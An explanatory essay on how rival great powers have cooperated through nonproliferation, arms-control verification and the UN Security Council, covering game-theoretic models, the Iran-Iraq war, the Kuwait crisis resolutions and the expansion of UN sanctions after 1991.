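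Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) uses game theory to explain why rival superpowers would cooperate to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Most states would rather not have nuclear weapons if their neighbours don't have them either. A few want them anyway, and if they succeed, the rest have less reason to hold back. Somebody therefore has to stop those few, but this is a burden, and each superpower is tempted to leave the work to the other or to let a client build a bomb that would strengthen its own side. Enforcement works only if both superpowers resist. Even together they can coerce only a handful of countries, so they also need most states to comply willingly. The model therefore combines the grand bargain theory of the treaty with the rival theory that it was a cartel of nuclear powers.

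It also offers an explanation for the timing. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in helping some allies work towards the bomb. Then France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much more difficult allies, and Washington and Moscow came to see the weapons' spread as a threat to their control of their own blocs.

Other evidence also fits the idea of collusion, including the Soviet warning to Washington in 1977 about a South African test site. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control sales. The Soviet Union supported the group early on, while France held out. Gavin and colleagues report that Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, said the West European allies had caused the most trouble. Coe and Vaynman also tested their predictions on data about how the superpowers reacted when states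 refused to join the treaty or broke it. They found support for the model and concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts part of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), he argues that Moscow always worried mainly about a West German bomb, not about China. On this view, the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe, and the NPT was partly a result of that change. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a German one would raise the danger of a third world war. When India tested its device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had already signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might be a useful counterweight to China.

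The United States made similar exceptions. It tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, failed, and settled for asking them to keep quiet and not to test. The superpowers seem to have enforced the rule together when neither risked losing an important ally. This pattern qualifies the collusion model but doesn't refute it, because the model assumes that enforcement is burdensome and that each side is tempted to shirk.

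The model also describes a world with two dominant powers. In the same collection, Julia Macdonald asks whether China would share the Soviet interest in colluding with Washington. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation that the NPT system has relied on.

### Restricting others and restricting oneself

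The superpowers found the NPT easier to accept than limits on their own forces, partly because it required them to give up less. Inspectors visited other states' reactors, so neither superpower had to reveal its secrets to the other. A state that broke the rules would also be much weaker than the states enforcing them, which made the threat of punishment credible. The Council could order that punishment unless a permanent member used its veto to protect the offender.

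Mutual restrictions have none of these advantages. Each power must convince a rival that it is complying, often by letting the rival monitor it. No authority above them, including the Council, can punish a violation. Cooperation therefore depends on each side believing it would detect cheating in time to respond.

Third-party restrictions have a different weakness. They depend on the restricted states continuing to accept unequal rules. At the first conference to review the NPT, in 1975, states without nuclear weapons harshly criticised the nuclear powers' lack of progress on disarmament. The test ban mixed the two kinds of restriction. It bound the countries that signed it, but it would have hurt newcomers more than the superpowers, which had already carried out hundreds of tests. France and China refused to sign.

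### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals sign few arms agreements, even when arming less would save them money, because inspections can reveal more than cheating. An agreement has to let each side probably detect the other's cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that a side would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement (the security requirement). An inspection that meets the first requirement can violate the second.

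As an example with invented numbers, suppose two rivals are dividing benefits worth 100 points. Without a deal, an arms race or a war leaves the inspecting state with 55 points and the inspected state with 40, and wastes the other 5. The inspected state can try to develop a new weapon. An attempt uses up 3 of its points and has a 20% chance of success, which would raise its share to 70. If the attempt fails, the deal continues unless the inspecting state detects the attempt, in which case the deal collapses and the inspected state gets 40.

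The inspecting state won't accept less than the 55 it could get from conflict, so it can offer at most 45 for compliance. If *d* is the chance of detection, secret arming is worth:

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × [40*d* + 45(1 − *d*)] − 3 = 47 − 4*d*

Secret arming is no longer worthwhile once its value falls to 45, which happens when the chance of detection is 50%. If satellites alone provide a 30% chance, secret arming is worth 45.8 and no deal will hold.

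Inspectors could raise the chance of detection to 80%, but they would also learn things that help their own side in a conflict. This would raise their side's payoff and lower the inspected state's by the same amount. The inspected state could then protect itself by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, for a payoff of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 − 3 = 43.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Inspecting state's payoff from conflict | Most the inspected state can get by complying | Its payoff from secret arming | Its payoff from expelling inspectors and arming | Result |
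|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 55 | 45 | 45.8 | n/a | No deal |
| Inspections that expose little | 80% | 56 | 44 | 43 | 43 | Deal |
| Inspections that expose a lot | 80% | 60 | 40 | 39.8 | 43 | No deal |

In the last row, inspections are good enough that a state no longer gains by arming secretly. The deal still fails because the inspecting state needs at least 60 points and the inspected state at least 43, which together exceed the 100 available. Less intrusive inspections wouldn't help. If exposure rises in proportion to the chance of detection, a state gains by cheating until that chance reaches 70%, but once it exceeds 50%, no division of the points satisfies both states.

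The model implies that without the exposure problem, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspection could be as thorough as necessary. This strong claim depends on inspection itself costing almost nothing. The model also implies that limits are hardest to agree on for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft, because they couldn't tell civilian production from military.

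The history of the superpowers' first limits on long-range missiles suggests that satellites helped make agreement possible. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. By 1972 spy satellites had improved enough for each side to count the other's launchers without entering its territory. Coe and Vaynman point out that SALT I limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could reliably see only the launchers. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is imperfect because the proposed freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers.

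The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow thought the aim was to find weaknesses in its weapons. American officials later realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive US factories, and the CIA suggested giving up on inspections entirely.

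One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from the outside and shared a first stage. American experts designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured a missile's second stage through its closed canister, so inspectors could recognise an SS-20 without learning much about the SS-25.

Soviet attitudes to inspections changed as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that inspections in Europe would reveal how disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. In the INF talks, the Soviet side eventually proposed letting inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than Washington wanted.

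It is hard to say how much of the agreement came from the better inspection method and how much from Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader. The scanner would have been little use if Moscow had still rejected every inspector. Vaynman has since given domestic politics more weight. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to its New Books Network page.

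### Did the limits cost anything?

Sceptics say that governments agree to give up only the weapons they no longer want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, mocks the idea that hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process.

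Several of these agreements support the objection. The test ban did not cover underground testing. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, while Soviet leaders still wanted them and violated the convention after signing it. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both sides later put several on each missile.

The ABM Treaty is harder to judge. Both countries had active missile defence programmes, but the American one was unpopular at home. The historian James Cameron argues that protests in American suburbs pushed Nixon towards compromise, although Vaynman, reviewing that work, found the link poorly supported. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration used the ABM talks to seek fewer weapons, a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time. A government can give up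 a weapon it wants if it cares more about stopping its rival from having one.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence against the sceptics. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, including modern ones that both had recently deployed. The Soviet SS-20 threatened targets across Europe, and American Pershing II missiles could reach the Soviet leadership with very little warning. Even so, both countries kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. The superpowers did accept limits on weapons they valued, but under these treaties they seldom gave up a weapon for which they had no substitute.

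The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew (HCSS, 2024). It had accused Russia for years of building a banned missile, and it did not need anyone's vote to leave.

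## 1987 to 1990: how the permanent members stopped blocking each other

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a new Soviet policy towards the UN in an article of 16 September 1987, while he was still negotiating the INF Treaty. His diplomats circulated the article at the UN with a letter dated 18 September. He wanted the Security Council to meet at foreign-minister level at the start of each General Assembly session, and sometimes in regions of tension or in the permanent members' capitals. He also asked the five permanent members to be the first to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, on terms to be agreed. The Soviet embassy in Canada printed an English version of the article in *A stronger UN*, a supplement to the Pacific Tribune newspaper.

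Moscow backed this up in October 1987 by announcing that it would pay its UN arrears, including almost $200 million for past peacekeeping. The United States then owed more than $200 million for the years up to 1986 and had paid nothing yet for 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Imperfect, but the Best Around*. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that a year later a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his country was ready to provide troops for UN peacekeeping forces.

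### The Iran-Iraq war and Resolution 598

The five permanent members had started working together a year before Gorbachev's article. Bardehle (1992), in *The Role of the United Nations in the Settlement of the Iran-Iraq War*, reconstructs their talks from interviews with diplomats and UN officials. In September 1986 lawyers at the American mission to the UN drafted an unsigned paper on the war between Iran and Iraq, which had begun in 1980. It proposed three Council resolutions. The first would order a ceasefire and threaten sanctions, the second would announce the sanctions if the fighting continued for two more weeks, and the third would impose them after another two. The British ambassador, Sir John Thomson, obtained Soviet agreement to a joint effort and presented the idea at a lunch for Council members in October. The Foreign Office in London reportedly reacted coldly.

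Sources differ on when the five permanent members began to cooperate. *An Evolving UN Security Council* (2010) starts in 1987, when the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invited the five to tackle the Iran-Iraq War. Bardehle's interviewees all rejected a UN background paper that dated the first meeting to February 1987. They said the five had long since agreed on the "elements" that Pérez de Cuéllar presented to the Council that January. Hageboutros, in *The Evolving Role of the Security Council in the Post-Cold War Period*, also favors an earlier date, 1986, when the powers agreed to give Pérez de Cuéllar a second term. The earlier date seems better supported, and it means that cooperation began before Gorbachev publicly explained his policy but some eighteen months after he took office.

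None of the five was neutral in the war. France and the Soviet Union sold large quantities of arms to Iraq, China was Iran's main supplier, and Britain leaned towards Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN's 'big five' meet behind closed doors on Iran-Iraq war*. The United States wanted an arms embargo on Iran, partly to repair its relations with the Arab oil states. In May 1987 the American official Richard Murphy promised Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, that the United States would push for the embargo. Later that month an Iraqi missile attack on an American frigate, the USS Stark, made the talks more urgent.

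On 20 July 1987 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 598, which found, in the language of Chapter VII, that a breach of the peace existed. It demanded a ceasefire and withdrawal to the recognised borders. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), US Secretary of State George Shultz stressed afterwards that all five permanent members had drafted the text. For Iran's benefit, the resolution included a clause under which the Secretary-General would explore setting up an inquiry into who was responsible for the war. It imposed no sanctions but hinted that they might follow.

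The permanent members never imposed an arms embargo on Iran. Iraq accepted the resolution, while Iran neither accepted nor rejected it. By September 1987 the United States was backing away from an immediate embargo, although the five held what the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Backs Off on Call for Iran Arms Embargo* called a rare working lunch and reaffirmed their support for the resolution. In February 1988 Shultz presented a draft embargo that would take effect after thirty more days of negotiation, but the Soviet Union would not agree to it. According to Bardehle, the other permanent members never opposed an embargo in principle and disagreed only about its timing. That may be generous, because China plainly disliked the idea, and repeated requests for more time can block an embargo as effectively as a vote against it.

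Iran accepted Resolution 598 in July 1988, after its position at the front had worsened. Two weeks earlier, an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ceasefire began on 20 August. The permanent members had supplied the terms for ending the war, but the pressure on Iran came mostly from the battlefield.

The Council's handling of the airliner also showed that the expectation of a veto could still change a resolution. Iran, supported by non-aligned members, wanted the Council to condemn the United States. To avoid an American veto, the Brazilian president of the Council proposed a text that expressed "deep distress" without condemning anyone, and it passed unanimously.

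### A habit of working together

The talks on Iran and Iraq gave the five permanent members a method they could reuse. They met privately, agreed on a text before showing it to the ten elected members, and often let the Council's president introduce it, so no government appeared as its sponsor. This spared them from taking sides in public. Elected members resented being left out. Italy's foreign minister, Giulio Andreotti, supported Resolution 598 but warned the five against making the procedure a rule.

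Bardehle writes that diplomats later used the experience in Namibia, Central America and Cambodia. The Western powers had vetoed arms embargoes on South Africa over Namibia in 1975 and 1976. In December 1988 the United States, with Soviet encouragement, brokered a settlement in which South Africa agreed to give up the territory and Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola. Namibia became independent in March 1990, and the next month the Council unanimously backed its admission to the UN. The superpowers had once vetoed membership applications from countries friendly to the other side.

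In Cambodia, the Soviet Union had supported the government that Vietnam installed after invading in 1978, while China had armed that government's opponents. The five permanent members wrote a framework for a peace settlement. All the Cambodian parties accepted it on 10 September 1990, and the Council endorsed it ten days later in Resolution 668.

UN peacekeeping also gave Gorbachev a face-saving way to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan, as Weiss, Forsythe and colleagues point out in *UN Security Operations*. The last troops left in February 1989.

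By 1990 the permanent members routinely agreed. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1990* lists thirteen resolutions between January and the end of July, all passed unanimously. In the same months the United States vetoed two drafts, one about Panama, which American troops had invaded in December 1989, and one about the Arab territories that Israel occupied. So the permanent members had largely stopped blocking each other over other countries' wars, but the United States still used its veto to protect itself and Israel.

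None of the settlements before August 1990 involved new mandatory sanctions. In most of them, the superpowers helped exhausted parties end wars that had become a burden to the superpowers too. It was not obvious that the same governments would agree to coerce a country that refused to give way, and they had failed to agree on this over Iran.

### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait early on 2 August 1990. The Council met the same day and adopted Resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded an immediate and unconditional withdrawal. Yemen's ambassador, Abdallah al-Ashtal, had been at the UN since 1971, first for South Yemen and, from May 1990, for the unified country. In an interview that December, when he was chairing the Council, he said he had never before seen it take such a decision within 24 hours (Paul 1991, *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution*).

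| Date (1990) | Resolution | Main content | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 660 | Condemned the invasion and demanded withdrawal | 14 | 0 | 0 (Yemen did not vote) |
| 6 August | 661 | Comprehensive sanctions | 13 | 0 | Cuba, Yemen |
| 25 August | 665 | Naval enforcement of the sanctions | 13 | 0 | Cuba, Yemen |
| 13 September | 666 | Rules on food for humanitarian needs | 13 | Cuba, Yemen | 0 |
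| 25 September | 670 | Extension of the embargo to air traffic | 14 | Cuba | 0 |
| 29 November | 678 | Authorisation of force after 15 January 1991 | 12 | Cuba, Yemen | China |

The sanctions of 6 August were far broader than those the Council imposed on Rhodesia in the first year of mandatory sanctions there, or at any time on South Africa. The trade ban also covered occupied Kuwait, and it exempted medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Iraq was unusually easy to cut off because it depended on exporting oil through pipelines and a narrow stretch of sea. By December the embargo had brought its economy "to a virtual standstill", according to the research website Sanctions and Security. Al-Ashtal put Iraq's losses at $100 million a day.

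Enforcement at sea was harder to agree on. In mid-August the United States announced that its navy would stop Iraqi trade at Kuwait's request, without a further Security Council vote. A British government summary, *Chinese Statements*, recorded that China had told its trading corporations to cease business with Iraq and Kuwait but would not support military enforcement. China nevertheless voted on 25 August for Resolution 665, which called on states with ships in the area to take whatever measures the circumstances required to halt and inspect shipping. The resolution did not mention force, which probably made it easier for China to accept.

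Naval enforcement of the 1990 embargo on Iraq had a precedent, since the Council had allowed Britain to stop oil tankers bound for Beira in 1966. But this time the operation was broader, and no permanent member openly resisted it. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, presided when the Council extended the embargo to aircraft on 25 September. *Gulf War*, a diplomatic telegram from the UK Mission to the UN, described a meeting of the five powers' military representatives on 29 October as a clear signal of their determination "to work together until Iraq backed down".

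The use of force was harder to agree on than sanctions. Al-Ashtal recalled that whenever members discussed it, China, and at first the Soviet Union, wanted any troops to serve under UN command, as Article 42 of the Charter seemed to envisage. The United States, which was sending most of the troops, wanted to keep command of them. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, spent much of November visiting the governments represented on the Council. A week before the vote, at least seven of the fifteen members were ready to support force, by a conservative count in the Los Angeles Times' *Yemen Stalls U.S. Push on Use of Force* (1990). The United States was in a hurry because its presidency of the Council would pass to Yemen at the end of the month.

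On 29 November the Council adopted Resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. It gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply and authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not complied by 15 January 1991. The text did not mention war, Article 42 or a UN command. Some people joked that the resolution rested on "Article 41-and-a-half", halfway between sanctions and force. Al-Ashtal considered it one of the most dangerous resolutions in the Council's history because it was so open to interpretation. The war began on 17 January.

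### What the votes earned and cost

The vote on force led to many stories of bribery and punishment, but the evidence for them is uneven. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Yemen Déjà Vu All Over Again*, by a critic of the war, accuses President George H. W. Bush of paying for support with "expensive bribes and political concessions". Al-Ashtal, who opposed the resolution, spoke of "pressures and inducements" and cited Ethiopia, whose poor relations with Washington suddenly improved.

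The Soviet Union and China both received benefits soon after the vote. On 12 December Bush waived a trade restriction so that the Soviet Union could buy food with up to $1 billion in American credit guarantees. Gulf monarchies reportedly promised the Soviet Union about $4 billion in loans. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, met Bush at the White House on 30 November, the day after China abstained. The United States had suspended most high-level contacts with China after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Within days the World Bank also approved a type of loan it had been withholding from China.

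The American credits and Qian's meeting with Bush are on the public record. The claim that they were given in exchange for votes is an allegation, but a plausible one, especially in China's case because of the timing. The credits are harder to interpret because Washington had other reasons to help Gorbachev through a winter of food shortages. A reward also doesn't prove that the vote would have gone the other way without it. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) accepts that states trade votes on many matters, including the use of force, but argues that the available evidence doesn't justify measures against the practice.

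Yemen's losses were much larger, and its vote on Resolution 678 caused fewer of them than people often assume. In the usual version, an American diplomat told al-Ashtal after he voted no that this was the most expensive vote he would ever cast, and punishment followed. The wording of that remark is doubtful. Al-Ashtal neither confirmed nor denied it when Paul put it to him as a press report quoting an unnamed US official, and Deen (2009) quotes a different threat, "the last time you will ever vote against a U.S. resolution". But Deen also reports that Washington cut off military aid, and Foreign Policy In Focus mentions an aid programme of $70 million.

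Saudi Arabia did Yemen the most harm, and did it earlier. The Saudis stopped their aid in August and then revoked the special residence and working rights of more than a million Yemenis, according to MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East. The Los Angeles Times' *Returning Yemenis Burden Economy* reported that the returning workers doubled Yemen's unemployment rate to 30%. By the time Baker reached Yemen on 22 November, at least 400,000 Yemenis had already been expelled, and he had raised the matter with the Saudis to try to win Yemen over. So the expulsions can't have been a response to the vote of 29 November. They were a response to Yemen's neutrality since August, and perhaps also to the recent unification of North and South Yemen, which MERIP's *Yemeni Workers Come Home* (1993) suggests had alarmed the Saudis and made Yemeni migrants look like a security risk.

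Yemen voted for five of the first ten resolutions and abstained on the sanctions, although Al-Ashtal said that it had "voted for all the main UN resolutions". It still applied the sanctions, and in 1990 it lost nearly $2 billion in Saudi, Kuwaiti and Iraqi aid, Iraqi oil, tourism and trade, according to MERIP's *Yemen Unification and the Gulf War* (1991), although money that returning migrants brought home softened the shock at first.

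Other poor countries also lost trade. By December the sanctions committee had made recommendations on requests for help from eighteen states, including Bangladesh, India, Romania and Yemen. They had applied under a Charter article for countries harmed by carrying out UN sanctions. None was a permanent member. France and the Soviet Union gave up a major arms customer, but their large economies could bear the loss.

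Side payments probably had little to do with the sanctions of 6 August. Four days was too short for much bargaining, and the allegations concern the later vote to authorize force.

### Voeten's model of the outside option

Voeten, who counted the vetoes of both periods, uses a model to explain why a state with a veto would let through a measure it dislikes. In the model, a superpower can act without the Council, and the possible policies are points on a line. The superpower's ideal outcome is at 0, and the ideal of the challenger, a rival with a veto, is at 1. The status quo, which continues if nobody acts, is at a point *q* between them. Each state's loss is the distance between its ideal and the actual outcome.

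If neither state can act outside the Council, the status quo stays in place because any change would make one of them worse off. The challenger vetoes any proposal closer to 0 than the status quo, and the superpower vetoes any proposal closer to 1.

The superpower may also be able to obtain its ideal outcome alone, at a loss of *c*, which could include money, casualties or the anger of other governments. The status quo gives it a loss of *q*. If *c* is smaller than *q*, its threat to act alone is credible, and the challenger can no longer keep the status quo by vetoing. The challenger must then choose between a compromise and unilateral action, which would give it a loss of 1. It prefers any compromise above 0 to unilateral action, and the superpower prefers any compromise below *c*, so both gain from a deal between 0 and *c*.

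Suppose the status quo is at 0.8. The table compares it with one possible compromise, at 0.4, and with unilateral action at two costs.

| Outcome | Superpower's loss | Challenger's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Compromise at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Superpower acts alone, *c* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Superpower acts alone, *c* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

When the penalty for acting alone is 0.5, the superpower prefers acting alone to the status quo. The challenger knows this and accepts 0.4, although it would have preferred 0.8. Any point between 0 and 0.5 would also work, and where the deal falls depends on which side has the stronger bargaining position. When the penalty is 0.9, the superpower prefers the status quo. Its threat to act alone is no longer credible, so the challenger vetoes the compromise and deadlock returns.

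A challenger rarely knows *c* exactly, and Voeten shows that this uncertainty can lead a superpower to act alone even when an agreement would have been better for everyone. If the superpower's true cost is 0.3 but the challenger believes it is 0.5, the challenger may hold out for a compromise at 0.4. The superpower then acts alone, although both would have been better off with a deal at 0.2. The challenger can also underestimate the cost, so a superpower whose true cost is 0.9 can get a compromise if the challenger believes its bluff.

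All of this assumes that the status quo is between the two ideal points. Voeten notes that when it is outside them, a compromise always exists. If the status quo is at 1.3, for instance, moving to 1 reduces the superpower's loss from 1.3 to 1 and the challenger's from 0.3 to zero, so neither needs to be threatened into accepting the move.

Iraq's seizure of Kuwait looks like a status quo of this second sort. Every permanent member preferred a restored Kuwait, which helps explain why they could agree on sanctions in four days. By November sanctions had become the status quo, and the question was whether to keep waiting or go to war. China, and initially the Soviet Union, preferred to wait or to put the troops under UN command, while the United States wanted permission to fight under its own command. The United States' outside option mattered because it had a large army in Saudi Arabia, allies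 willing to join it and a legal argument that Kuwait's right of self-defence was enough to justify force. Resolution 678 gave the United States most of what it wanted but delayed any attack by 47 days and tied it to the Council's earlier resolutions on Kuwait.

The model also fits the failed arms embargo on Iran. Acting alone, the United States could stop its own sales but not China's. It therefore had no outside option that would have achieved the same result, and Moscow and Beijing could delay at little risk.

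It fits the Soviet veto of January 1980 less well, since the United States could sanction Iran on its own then too. Perhaps Moscow saw no point in compromising over measures that Washington had already taken, but the quarrel over Afghanistan seems a simpler explanation.

Voeten's model does not explain why a superpower that can act alone would care so much about a vote. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that going through the Council reassures foreign leaders and their publics about the superpower's intentions, because the Council's members have such varied interests. This would explain why Baker worked hard for the support of Yemen, the only Arab member, whose vote he did not need. The two accounts are compatible if we treat other countries' suspicion as one of the disadvantages of acting alone.

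### Why the blocking stopped

Gorbachev attributed Soviet cooperation to a change of mind. Soviet writers at the time agreed and denied that American strength had forced it. One of them argued in *The Irreconcilable Struggle Is Behind Us*, published in the Los Angeles Times, that the American policy of strength since 1980 had produced only confrontation and that relations improved once Gorbachev began his reforms at home. These writers had an obvious interest in that account, but the order of events partly supports it, since Soviet cooperation began in 1986 and covered conflicts in which the United States had little power to impose a result.

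Experience may have shaped Soviet policy as much as ideas did. In January 1980 the Soviet ambassador called the seizure of American diplomats a bilateral dispute. In 1985 militants in Lebanon kidnapped Soviet diplomats, and Gorbachev later proposed a UN tribunal to investigate international terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Soviets' New International Stance*.

Soviet weakness is harder to separate from changed beliefs, because it helped to cause them. The war in Afghanistan was going badly, and by 1990 Moscow needed Western credit. But weakness alone doesn't explain why a government would stop using its veto. Casting a veto takes no money or military strength, and a declining power might well hold on to it as the one power it still shares equally with the strongest states. Nor does a need to save money explain why Moscow paid $200 million in old UN bills. Weakness explains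 why the Soviet Union wanted to leave expensive conflicts and, in 1990, why it didn't want to offend Washington, but it was Gorbachev who chose to pursue both aims through the UN.

American power shaped the terms of the decision to use force, though it did little to start the thaw. China is the clearest example. It had not changed its outlook as Gorbachev had and was wary of coercion throughout, yet it supported the sanctions and then did not block the war.

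A clear violation had not been enough to bring the permanent members together in 1980. When Iraq attacked Iran that September, the Council called for an end to the fighting but did not ask Iraq to withdraw, and it imposed no sanctions. Iran was then holding American hostages and had few supporters, whereas Kuwait had many in 1990, as well as a great deal of oil. Iraq also declared the whole of Kuwait annexed within a week of invading. By then the permanent members had spent four years learning to draft resolutions jointly, and all five wanted Iraq to leave. The Soviet change of policy was probably the most important of these explanations, because without it the Kuwait crisis could easily have become another contest between the superpowers over a Soviet arms customer.

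## 1991 to 2010: the surge in sanctions and the issues it reached

The victory in Kuwait encouraged the Security Council to take on conflicts it had previously left alone. Malone (2004), in *The UN Security Council*, describes an "era of euphoria" from March 1991 to October 1993. In those 31 months the Council adopted 185 resolutions, compared with 685 in the previous 46 years, and launched fifteen peacekeeping operations, compared with seventeen. Enthusiasm fell after eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia in October 1993, but the Council kept sanctioning new targets for the rest of the decade.

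| Year | Target | Reason the Council gave | First measures | Permanent members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait | Nearly all trade | None |
| 1991 | Yugoslavia | Fighting as the federation broke up | Arms | None |
| 1992 | Somalia | Civil war and its toll on civilians | Arms | None |
| 1992 | Libya | Failure to renounce terrorism | Flights, arms, diplomatic staff | China |
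| 1992 | Liberia | Civil war | Arms | None |
| 1992 | Khmer Rouge areas of Cambodia | Refusal to carry out the peace agreement | Oil | China |
| 1993 | Haiti | Refusal to restore the elected president after a coup | Oil, arms, government funds | None |
| 1993 | UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola | Return to war after losing an election | Arms, oil | None |
| 1994 | Rwanda | Mass killing of civilians | Arms | None |
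| 1996 | Sudan | Failure to hand over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president | Diplomatic staff, officials' travel | China, Russia |
| 1997 | Sierra Leone | Coup | Oil, arms, junta members' travel | None |
| 1998 | Yugoslavia again | Violence in Kosovo | Arms | China |
| 1999 | The Taliban in Afghanistan | Sheltering Osama bin Laden | Flights, funds | None |

Cambodia is a doubtful entry because the Council called for the oil cut-off but did not order it. *Sharpening International Sanctions* (Stremlau 1996) leaves Cambodia out and counts eight targets between 1990 and 1994.

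Only the sanctions on Iraq began with one state's invasion of another. The rest concerned civil wars, coups or terrorism. These had precedents, as Stremlau points out, because the Council had already sanctioned Rhodesia and South Africa over how they were governed. In the 1990s it extended that exception to many more countries.

### How the "threat to the peace" widened

In March 1991, soon after the fighting in Kuwait stopped, Saddam Hussein's forces crushed a Kurdish uprising in northern Iraq, and refugees fled towards Turkey and Iran. *Security Council resolution 688* (1991) condemned the repression but identified the threat to peace as its "consequences", meaning the flow of refugees and armed incursions across borders. It recalled Article 2(7), on domestic jurisdiction, did not cite Chapter VII and ordered no enforcement. On that wording, a government that repressed its people without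 driving them across a border would have posed no threat to peace. Even so, the resolution got only ten votes, one more than it needed. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against, and China and India abstained.

A year later the Council extended the idea to terrorism. The United States and Britain had accused two Libyans of blowing up an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people, and France suspected Libya of destroying another over Niger. In resolution 748 of March 1992, the Council found that Libya's failure to show "by concrete actions" that it had renounced terrorism, and to meet the Council's earlier requests, was a threat to peace. It did not find that terrorism in general was one. Ten members voted in favour, and five, including China, abstained. Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty entitled it to try the suspects itself. In April 1992 the International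 Court of Justice refused to intervene, on the provisional view that Libya's duty to obey the Council took priority over the treaty under Article 103 of the UN Charter.

The Council went further in Somalia. By late 1992, famine was spreading amid the country's civil war, and armed groups were stealing food aid. In resolution 794 that December, the Council found that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was a threat to peace and authorised an American-led force to protect relief supplies. This time it did not base the finding on refugees crossing borders, but it limited the precedent by stressing the situation's "unique character" and the need for an "exceptional response". Somalia had no functioning government that could object, and the vote was unanimous.

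In Haiti, the army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. When the Council imposed sanctions in June 1993, it qualified the decision heavily. It noted that Haiti's ambassador, who still represented Aristide, had asked for sanctions, that the Organization of American States had already acted, and that more refugees might leave for neighbouring countries. It then found a threat to peace "in these unique and exceptional circumstances". In July 1994, when it authorised an invasion to restore Aristide, it used much the same language as it had for Somalia.

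These phrases let wary governments support a measure without accepting a general right to intervene, and China voted for both the Somali operation and the 1993 sanctions on Haiti. They did less to restrain later decisions. The Council responded to another coup, in Sierra Leone, with sanctions in 1997, and on terrorism it eventually dropped the case-by-case approach. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it declared every act of international terrorism a threat to peace, according to *The Security Council at the Dawn of the Twenty-First Century* (Teixeira 2003), a study by an experienced Council diplomat. Two weeks later, in resolution 1373, the Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and imposed other duties on them. Several of these duties came from a treaty that had not yet entered into force, so states that had never ratified it now had to follow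 its main rules.

In 1996, Stremlau thought the consensus behind sanctions would be hard to sustain. China disliked the Council's growing interest in how governments treated their citizens, and many small states feared for their own sovereignty. Burundi's neighbours had just sanctioned it after a coup, and Stremlau thought such regional measures might seem more legitimate than the Council's. The worry was reasonable but premature, because the permanent members kept agreeing to new sanctions for more than a decade.

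### Whom the sanctions left alone

No permanent member was ever a target of sanctions. Stremlau observed that their vetoes guaranteed this, and that smaller states resented it. Teixeira called a permanent member's own territory perhaps "the greatest of taboos". The Council had never discussed Northern Ireland, New Caledonia, Chechnya or Tibet, and Teixeira predicted that it never would.

Seven of the twelve targets were in Africa, where the permanent members had fewer interests to protect. Several targets had lost a great power's support by the time the Council sanctioned them. The Soviet Union had armed Iraq, China had armed the Khmer Rouge, and the United States had armed UNITA, but none still thought its former client worth defending.

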